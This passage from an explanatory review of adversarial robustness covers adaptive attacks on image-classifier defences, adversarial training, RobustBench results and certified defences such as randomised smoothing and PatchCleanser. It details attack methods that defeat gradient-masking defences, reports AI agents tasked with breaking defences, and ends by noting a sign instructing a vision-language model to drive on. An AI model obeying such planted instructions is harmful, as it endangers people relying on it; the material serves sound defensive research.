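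A team from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind soon reported that an adaptive attack had reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its perturbation limit, because it ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The largest change was about 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. The team acknowledged the mistake.

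They then corrected the attack and combined their results with those of a second team, which included Croce and Hein. The new version of the paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), first checked whether the original attack had been strong enough to test the defence. The researchers modified the defended network so that every image definitely had an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

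They next trained the defence with its designers' public code, without adversarial training, and attacked 100 test images. Each middle row in the table adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
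| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps and draws, and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best result per image from both teams' attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while computing the attack. Perturbations computed on this simpler copy worked better against the real defence than those computed on it directly, evidently because CrossMax had been masking the gradients.

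Fort was right about the first attack, but his note came before the corrected one and doesn't rebut it. He also reported that a properly limited attack left a stronger version of the defence, using all 54 layers of the network, with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues did not test that version because its designers had not released it. Fort described his figure as preliminary, and 20% would be less than half of the original 48%. Both sides' measurements suggest that the first claims were much too high, though the defence may still provide some robustness.

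Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures. When he showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes, they mostly agreed with the network that a house was a road and the sea was a mountain. The true class may have changed too, as with Gaziv and colleagues' altered animals. But two small images and a restricted choice of answers can't show how often this happens. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, only some perturbations resembled the target class.

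The multi-resolution idea is still useful for generating images and for making perturbations that transfer to vision-language models. But interpretable changes are unreliable evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable changes and proved weak. They recommend that attackers save their final images and use a separate program to check that the perturbations stay within the budget, which would have caught their own mistake.

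### Can AI agents break defences?

If adaptive attacks need an expert for every defence, testing will always lag behind new proposals. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could devise the attacks instead. They gave AI agents the code for 75 defences, 24 from a self-study course and 51 from real research projects. The course defences were of the same kinds but had clean, simple code. An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

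An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. (The paper is inconsistent about the second figure, giving 6 of the 51 in one place and 9 in another.) An agent based on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did worse on the exercises, breaking 54%, but better on the real defences, breaking 21%. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real code.

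Most failures happened before the attack itself. On the 51 real defences, the Claude 3.7 agent got the model running in a usable form in 31 cases, obtained gradients in 22, carried out a working one-step attack in 13 and a working iterative attack in 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version didn't have. When the agents obtained masked gradients, they failed to recognise and fix the problem.

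These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that newer agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, but those attacks targeted language models rather than image classifiers.

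## How much protection does adversarial training give?

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images, which makes its weights harder to exploit. It is one of the few defences that held up when other teams attacked it, because it does not depend on hiding the gradient. It protects against many attacks, but the best networks still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

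### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to lower the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ for the network, and E for the average over training images x with correct labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. One round of training works as follows:

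1. Take a batch of training images, often one or two thousand.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the attacked images. The weights have changed, so the next batch needs new attacks.

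Suppose a picture of a cat has a loss of 0.1 when unaltered and 3.0 after the attack. Ordinary training on this picture would hardly change the weights, because the network already gets it right. Adversarial training changes them to reduce the 3.0 loss on the attacked version.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the result of training depends on how well the attack approximates it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training on CIFAR-100 using one-step attacks, which take less computation, with training using ten-step attacks. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, one of the one-step methods gave a robust accuracy of 22.68%, close to the 23.78% from ten steps. With a limit of 32/255, the same method gave 0%, compared with 4.13% from ten steps.

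### Why ten steps cost so much

Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of computing the logits for an image. Computing the gradient with respect to the weights takes about as much work as two more forward passes, so an ordinary training round takes about three.

Each attack step needs one forward pass and a gradient with respect to the pixels only, which takes about as much computation as another forward pass. Ten steps therefore take the equivalent of 20 forward passes. The ordinary update adds three, bringing the total to 23, almost eight times the usual amount. The version that Bartoldson and colleagues used takes 27, or nine times the usual amount, because its loss compares the attacked image with the unaltered one and the network has to process both.

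### Balancing two kinds of error

That version is TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe its loss as a combination of the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a measure of how much the attack changes the network's predictions:

L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q, it is the sum of p_i ln(p_i/q_i) over all classes, and it is zero when the lists are identical.

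Suppose the network gives cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 for an unaltered image of a cat, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 after the attack. The ordinary loss is 0.42 and the divergence is 0.15. With β = 5, the total is 0.42 + 5 × 0.15 = 1.17. The divergence term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises any change in the predictions, even on images that the network already gets wrong.

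A larger β usually makes a network more robust and less accurate on unaltered images, but the best value depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), raised β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and peaked at β = 3.

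### Hundreds of millions of synthetic images

Adversarial training overfits badly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 passes through the training set, the training program began to make smaller changes to the weights. The network's accuracy on attacked test images jumped, then fell as training continued. Its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, but the improvement no longer carried over to new images.

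More training images reduce the problem, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers train a diffusion model to generate more. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data and tested each network using 40 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Share of generated images (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
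| 0 | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 50 | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90 | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100 | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Generated images improved both scores by about 17 percentage points. The gain may be smaller for other networks, since transformers need a lot of data. The researchers also did not stop training early, which would have limited overfitting in the first row and might have reduced the gain.

The most robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used 500 million training samples, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The generated images came from a pool of 300 million different images. Another of their networks was trained only on generated images and still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

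### The best results so far

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that they exclude defences that use randomness, run an optimisation while classifying, or have gradients that are generally zero, because such defences often only make attacks harder to compute. The leaderboard therefore leaves out most purification methods.

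Bunzel ranks a network from *MeanSparse* (2024) first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. *MeanSparse* takes the best network by Bartoldson and colleagues and adds a step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The RobustBench leaderboard also lists an adaptive attack that replaces the gradient of this step with an approximation. That attack reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

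The added step seems to have masked gradients without making the network more robust. RobustBench's figures for another network, 68.94% with the step and 71.07% without it, suggest the same.

The table gives the leading results on each dataset. The robust accuracies are AutoAttack scores.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 |
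| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | *MeanSparse* | 93.60 | 75.28 (73.10 under the adaptive attack) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | *MeanSparse* | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | *MeanSparse* | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45 | 44.07 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | *MeanSparse* | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The ImageNet record needs the same caution as the CIFAR-10 record. The best network without the added step scored 59.56%, so about 60% is a safer estimate of what adversarial training achieves on ImageNet.

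Wu and colleagues' transformer would lead on CIFAR-10 if its score holds up, but they measured the score themselves, and the network is not among the top three on RobustBench. Its absence is only weak evidence against the score, because Bunzel found no network from after 2024 on the leaderboard, and RobustBench's code had last changed in March 2025 when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked it that August. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, still lists the network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first.

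Progress in robust accuracy has slowed. In an early copy of RobustBench's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the network by Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% and the best network of late 2020 has 65.87%. Over the next four years, the best robust accuracy rose by about eight points.

### What robustness costs in accuracy

Papers on adversarial training rarely report how accurate the network would have been without it. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of the best standard network and that of a standard network of the same design. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

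| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy (%) | Compared with the best standard network | Compared with the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The first comparison shows how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a robust network over the best one available. It overstates the loss caused by adversarial training itself, because the best standard networks also have better designs and some were trained on enormous private image collections. The second comparison uses networks of the same design.

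But Bunzel could find the exact design for only 90 of the networks and used a similar one for 94 others. With exact matches alone, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 13.96 points instead of 17.47. The training also differs, because many of the standard scores come from the papers that first described each design, or from older training recipes, while recent robust networks were trained on millions of generated images. A standard network trained on the same images might be more accurate, in which case the second comparison understates the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

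Training the same networks with and without adversarial examples is a fairer test. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this with three sizes of transformer on ImageNet. Standard training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%, and adversarial training lowered them by about ten percentage points.

The most robust networks lose less clean accuracy than the average on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best standard network. On ImageNet, the gap is still 13.06 points. These losses are on ordinary images, so they occur even if nobody attacks the system.

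### Is the trade-off inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent, so that better training could not remove it. The earlier example of a faint pixel pattern and ear shape shows how this can happen. Ear shape alone identifies 84.1% of the cats and dogs, while the best classifier that uses both measurements identifies 98.7%. Now let an attacker change each measurement by 0.2:

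| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both measurements | 98.7 | 8.7 |
| Uses ear shape only | 84.1 | 83.1 |

The attacker can give every cat the faint pattern of a typical dog, so a classifier that relies on the pattern can't resist the attack. Without the pattern, a classifier can't get above 84.1% accuracy. More training images wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the animals' measurements.

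This proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. The trade-off depends on ear shape being an unreliable guide. If the robust features were enough to tell the animals apart, a classifier could ignore the faint pattern without losing accuracy. People recognise most photographs correctly from features that survive small perturbations, so the robust features in photographs may well be enough. In 2022, Pang and colleagues objected to the definition of robustness and argued that a better definition could reconcile robustness with accuracy.

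Experiments also suggest that part of the present loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. In Wu and colleagues' tests, training with generated images raised both clean and robust accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more or clearer training images reduced both clean and robust error for transformers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. In *RobustART* (2021), adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.5/255 improved the clean accuracy of transformers but reduced that of convolutional networks.

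Other methods improve one kind of accuracy only at the expense of the other. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a standard one, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leading network's, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others from the previous five years that were designed to improve the trade-off, so researchers don't consider the problem solved.

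The unavoidable loss of accuracy from adversarial training probably depends on how large a perturbation the attacker is allowed. There may be no unavoidable loss at 0.5/255, but at 8/255 on tiny images, an attacker can sometimes remove features that people also need.

### A forecast from scaling laws

If more data and larger networks help, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

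L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Poorer generated images raise B and E, so the researchers could also estimate what would happen with perfect ones.

Even then, the formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching the human level, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations, nearly a billion times the computation used for the leading network. Running that many operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies were using in 2024.

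The formula made good predictions within the range of the experiments. It predicted the loss for two image generators that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also predicted that the previous record-holder was too large for the computation used to train it, and a network less than a third of the size, trained with the same computation, proved about one point more robust.

The forecast for 10^30 operations is much less certain, because it extends the curve far beyond any experiment. It also covers only one family of convolutional networks, trained with TRADES on one dataset. A different design or training method could reach the same accuracy with far less computation. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs better methods, not just more computing power.

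### Test images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues wondered whether the predicted plateau reflected a flaw in the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions of these images, and the three people then classified the originals.

The participants' accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. The researchers estimated that humans would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set, assuming they classified the other 7,371 images correctly.

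People also make ordinary mistakes, especially with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it does not follow that 10% of the images had lost their original class. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network. The rest showed nothing clear.

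If an altered image of a horse looks like a deer to people, the benchmark still counts "deer" as an error. A network that classified every image as people do therefore could not score 100%.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. These images account for just over a quarter of the network's errors. The other 1,902 errors were on images that still showed their original class, and the network remains well short of human performance.

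The estimate is rough because the study had only three participants, all from the research team. The comparison between people and the network is also unequal, because AutoAttack searched for the network's weaknesses but not for people's. Deleting these 727 images would not fix the benchmark permanently. AutoAttack computes new perturbations for every network, and those computed on robust networks are the most likely to change what people see, so the share of invalid images may rise as networks become more robust.

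### Attacks that the training did not cover

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist one kind of change, up to a set size. Larger changes are harder to resist. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports robust accuracies for a small network on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% for changes of size 8/255, 33.30% for 12/255, 22.29% for 16/255 and 11.48% for 32/255.

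A network trained against attacks in one norm can fail against attacks in another, even when the total change is small. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the per-value limit of 8/255. To stay within that limit, the attacker would have to spread the change over at least 254 values. A network trained at 8/255 was therefore not trained against the more concentrated L2 attacks. Talluri tested ten such networks from RobustBench with attacks measured in three norms, and reports that testing with only one norm misses some of their worst failures.

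Patches and rotations are further still from the training images. No budget limits the changes inside a patch. People hardly notice a small rotation, but it can also take an image far outside the budget. For example, a pixel at the edge of a black object on a white background turns from black to white when the edge moves past it. RobustBench tests L-infinity and L2 attacks and common kinds of image damage, so its scores don't measure how well a network resists patches or rotations.

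A defender can include these attacks in training by searching for the worst case over patch positions or angles instead of faint perturbations. But the defender has to choose the attacks in advance, and searching over several types adds computation to training that already requires a lot of it.

Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three robust networks classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across all the types of damage in the collection that includes the fog images. In *PRBench*, which covers 229 networks, adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random perturbations more than methods designed to do so, though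 those methods kept a higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

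## What protection can be proved?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly under the attacks researchers have tried, so it is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can change an image's label. Certified accuracy, the share of test images a model classifies correctly with such a proof, is therefore a lower bound.

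One approach is to analyse the network itself. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report that exact methods can determine whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label, but nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Conservative methods can handle larger networks. They either prove that the label is safe or give no answer, so they may fail to certify an image even when no perturbation within the budget would change its label. At the time, neither kind worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

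### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem with randomised smoothing, which proves a property of a vote among a network's predictions instead of analysing the network itself. The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each and classifies them all with an ordinary network. The final answer is the label that the most copies receive.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel value, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

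R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. As before, Φ⁻¹ gives the number of standard deviations below which a given share of a bell curve lies. Earlier researchers had proved smaller radii for the same method. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger one from p alone.

For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changes each value by 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step. The usual L-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an L2 norm of up to 6.1, more than five times the certified radius. The radius also allows little change in any one place, since altering six colour values by half the brightness range each would exceed it.

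The proof works because a perturbation moves all the noisy copies by the same amount. The attacker needs this shift to carry enough copies across the network's class boundary. For a given p, the worst boundary for the defender is a flat one at right angles to the shift. If the shift has size d, the share of copies that keep the original label is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces this share from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1.0 reduces it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 reduces it to 50%. With any other boundary, at least as many copies keep their label, so a smaller shift cannot change the vote.

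Ford and colleagues used this formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error, but the error was sometimes much closer than predicted. For the vote, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, however irregular the network's boundaries are.

### The cost of certainty

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph and used a cautious lower estimate of p. This left at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was too large. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest provable radius at this confidence level is about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000.

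Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Classifying a photograph without computing its radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. However, the method gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie.

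More noise extends the radius but hides more of the image. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) claims the best certified accuracy so far. The table compares its ImageNet results with the original ones.

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, certified (%) | Clean (%) | Hedayatnia and colleagues, certified (%) | Clean (%) |
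|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 74 | 79 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 40 | 68 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 29 | 68 |

Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier, and part from removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification, a method Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the diffusion model's mistakes left pictures unlike those the classifier had learned from, so they trained the classifier on the noise it handled worst. They tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points at a radius of 0.5, so their six-point lead over the 2022 method at that radius is uncertain.

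The diffusion purifiers that adaptive attacks defeated also add noise and then remove it. Smoothing has a proof because it counts votes over thousands of noisy copies of the image and guarantees protection only within the computed radius. The proof treats the diffusion model and the classifier as a single function, so it holds however well an attacker understands either.

On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at a radius of 0.5. The best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 87.28% at the same radius. The gap is partly because certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while testing against attacks gives an upper bound. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used an older network, ResNet-110, so that they could compare smoothing methods fairly.

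Recent work has focused on making certification faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise by treating the network as locally linear, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote from the original picture in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin that they set using separate images. Their certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that from a standard vote. After about 100,000 pictures, the method has saved as much computing time as the training took.

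That margin is reliable only if new pictures come from the same source as the pictures used to set it. An attacker can supply pictures that don't, and can also try to fool the second network. Counting votes on the picture being classified doesn't require this assumption.

### Masks that must cover the patch

Randomised smoothing is little help against patches, because repainting two pixels can exceed its radius. A certified patch defence instead assumes that the attacker can make any change within one region no larger than a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduced a defence of this kind that works with any image classifier.

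PatchCleanser hides parts of the picture with masks. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so for every possible position, at least one mask must cover the whole patch. Consider a picture that is a single row of seven pixels, with a patch two pixels wide. Three masks are enough:

| Mask | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
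| A | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | |
| B | | | ■ | ■ | ■ | | |
| C | | | | | ■ | ■ | ■ |

Mask A covers a patch on pixels 1–2 or 2–3, mask B covers one on 3–4 or 4–5, and mask C covers one on 5–6 or 6–7. In general, if the masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, which here is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For photographs, the researchers space the masks both horizontally and vertically and normally use 36.

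One of these masks removes the patch, but the defender can't tell which, and the patch may control the label under all the others. PatchCleanser therefore applies the masks in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture under each mask separately. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set to it in turn. If the label stays the same throughout, it returns that label.
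3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and a patch on pixels 3 and 4 makes the classifier label it "cat". The grid gives the label under every pair of masks. Using the same mask twice has the same effect as using it once, so the diagonal from top left to bottom right gives the first-round labels. Masks A and C leave pixel 4 visible even when used together, so the patch can still control the label for that pair.

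| | Add A | Add B | Add C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mask A** | cat | dog | cat |
| **Mask B** | dog | dog | dog |
| **Mask C** | cat | dog | cat |

The first round gives "cat", "dog" and "cat". The minority label, "dog", comes from mask B. It stays the same whichever second mask is added, so PatchCleanser returns "dog".

### Why agreement proves the label

The proof requires the classifier to label the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks, which researchers can check on a test set. Once mask B hides the patch, the attacked picture is identical to the unaltered picture under the same mask. Every label in B's row and column must therefore be "dog", whatever the patch contains. The attacker can influence only the other four labels, for which pixel 4 stays visible, and no choice of these makes PatchCleanser return "cat":

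- The first step can't return "cat", because the label under mask B is "dog".
- The second step can't return "cat", because every row of the grid contains a "dog" in B's column.
- The third step can't return "cat" either. If "cat" were the majority label, mask B would be in the minority and the second step would already have returned "dog".

The argument works for any number of masks and any patch they cover. Pictures that pass don't need testing against such patches, because the proof already applies to every attack that uses one.

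The next table gives Xiang and colleagues' results with a vision transformer, for one square patch anywhere in the picture.

| Dataset | Patch area (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| ImageNette | 2 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 99.0 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 98.7 | 89.1 |

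The same transformer without the defence classified 84.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adversarial training reduces it far more. The best earlier certified defence had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture.

PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. With 36 masks, it took 0.67 seconds per photograph. A version with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

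### When the picture may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's check needs an unaltered picture and its correct label, so it can establish what share of a test set is safe, but not whether the label it gives a new photograph is safe. Using the classifier's own label instead doesn't solve this. If a patch has changed "dog" to "cat" in a picture that was certifiable before the attack, the mask over the patch restores "dog", so the labels disagree and the picture fails the check.

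*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the label of a picture, MRCert keeps that label. Otherwise, it looks for a mask under which adding any two more leaves the label unchanged, and returns that label. It certifies the label if adding any three masks also leaves it unchanged.

This certificate guarantees that changing any single patch-sized region of the input image would not alter the label MRCert returns. The original image differs from the attacked one only within such a region, so MRCert must give both the same label.

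The researchers tested MRCert on 500 ImageNet photographs with 16-by-16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the picture. Of the attacked photographs that the unprotected classifier got wrong, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1%. PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure was 24.8%.

The stricter check reduces certified accuracy on unaltered photographs. For the smaller patch, MRCert certified 57.8% of them and PatchCURE 63.5%. For the larger patch, MRCert certified 39.5% and PatchCURE 53.4%. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor to certify the whole ImageNet validation set, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

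A certificate from MRCert proves only that a patch has not changed the label, assuming that the picture contains at most one patch of the stated size. If the classifier would have mislabelled the unaltered photograph, MRCert may certify the wrong label.

### Finding patches without a proof

Many other defences try to find a patch and remove it. Kumar and Agarwal's list includes PatchZero, which sets the suspected region to zero, and a defence that uses a diffusion model to locate the patch. These methods depend on recognising patches that their designers have never seen.

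Kumar and Agarwal tested this by training detectors to distinguish patched pictures from unaltered ones. The best method was right for 99.0% of ImageNet pictures on average when they trained and tested it on the same patch. With training on one patch and testing on nine others, the best average was 76.9%, and random noise lowered it by another five to six percentage points. The researchers warn that high scores on familiar patches can create a "false sense of security".

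Training on only one patch made the test difficult, and training on a variety of patches might produce a better detector. But the test was also easy, because other researchers had designed the ten patches to fool classifiers, not to evade these detectors. An adaptive attacker could optimise a patch against the classifier and the detector together.

Earlier defences give reason to expect such an attack to work. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2023 showing that unproven patch defences, including two from 2018 and 2019, were vulnerable. In late 2025, *From Vulnerability to Robustness* still listed adaptive attackers and physical conditions among the open problems for patch defences.

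Detection of an attack can also be proved. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method, raises an alarm when the labels under different masks disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, its certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74.3% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, higher than PatchCleanser's. But its proof covers only detection, so an attacker can still trigger an alarm every time. That may be acceptable if a person can check the picture, but not in a driverless car.

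### What the certificates do not cover

A certificate doesn't apply to attacks beyond its stated limits. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% when the defender allows for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the picture, and to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of it. The original toaster patch had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed 90% of the time, so PatchCleanser's main tests, which used patches of up to 3%, don't apply to it at that size.

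The guarantee also weakens if the attacker can vary the patch's shape or use more than one patch. Of 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. They certified 63.2% against a single patch of 2%, but only 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each. The defender has to choose the masks for each case in advance.

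Changes in lighting can exceed the radius of a smoothing certificate even when nobody would notice them. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 photograph by one step out of 255 is a change with an L2 norm of 1.52, more than the radius of 1.16 in the earlier example. Rotating an object or bending its surface can change the pixels even more. Park and colleagues note that researchers have extended smoothing to other norms and to image transformations, but each extension needs its own proof.

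Patch certificates assume that nothing outside the patch changes. A bright sticker might make the camera darken the rest of the picture, and the proof would no longer apply. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that use a projector or a translucent film on the lens, which can alter the whole picture.

PatchCleanser's proof would cover a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple if the label fitted within the allowed patch size, because the proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows. The proof doesn't cover a sign that tells a vision-language model to drive on, because the model's error there is obeying the sign rather than mislabelling the scene.

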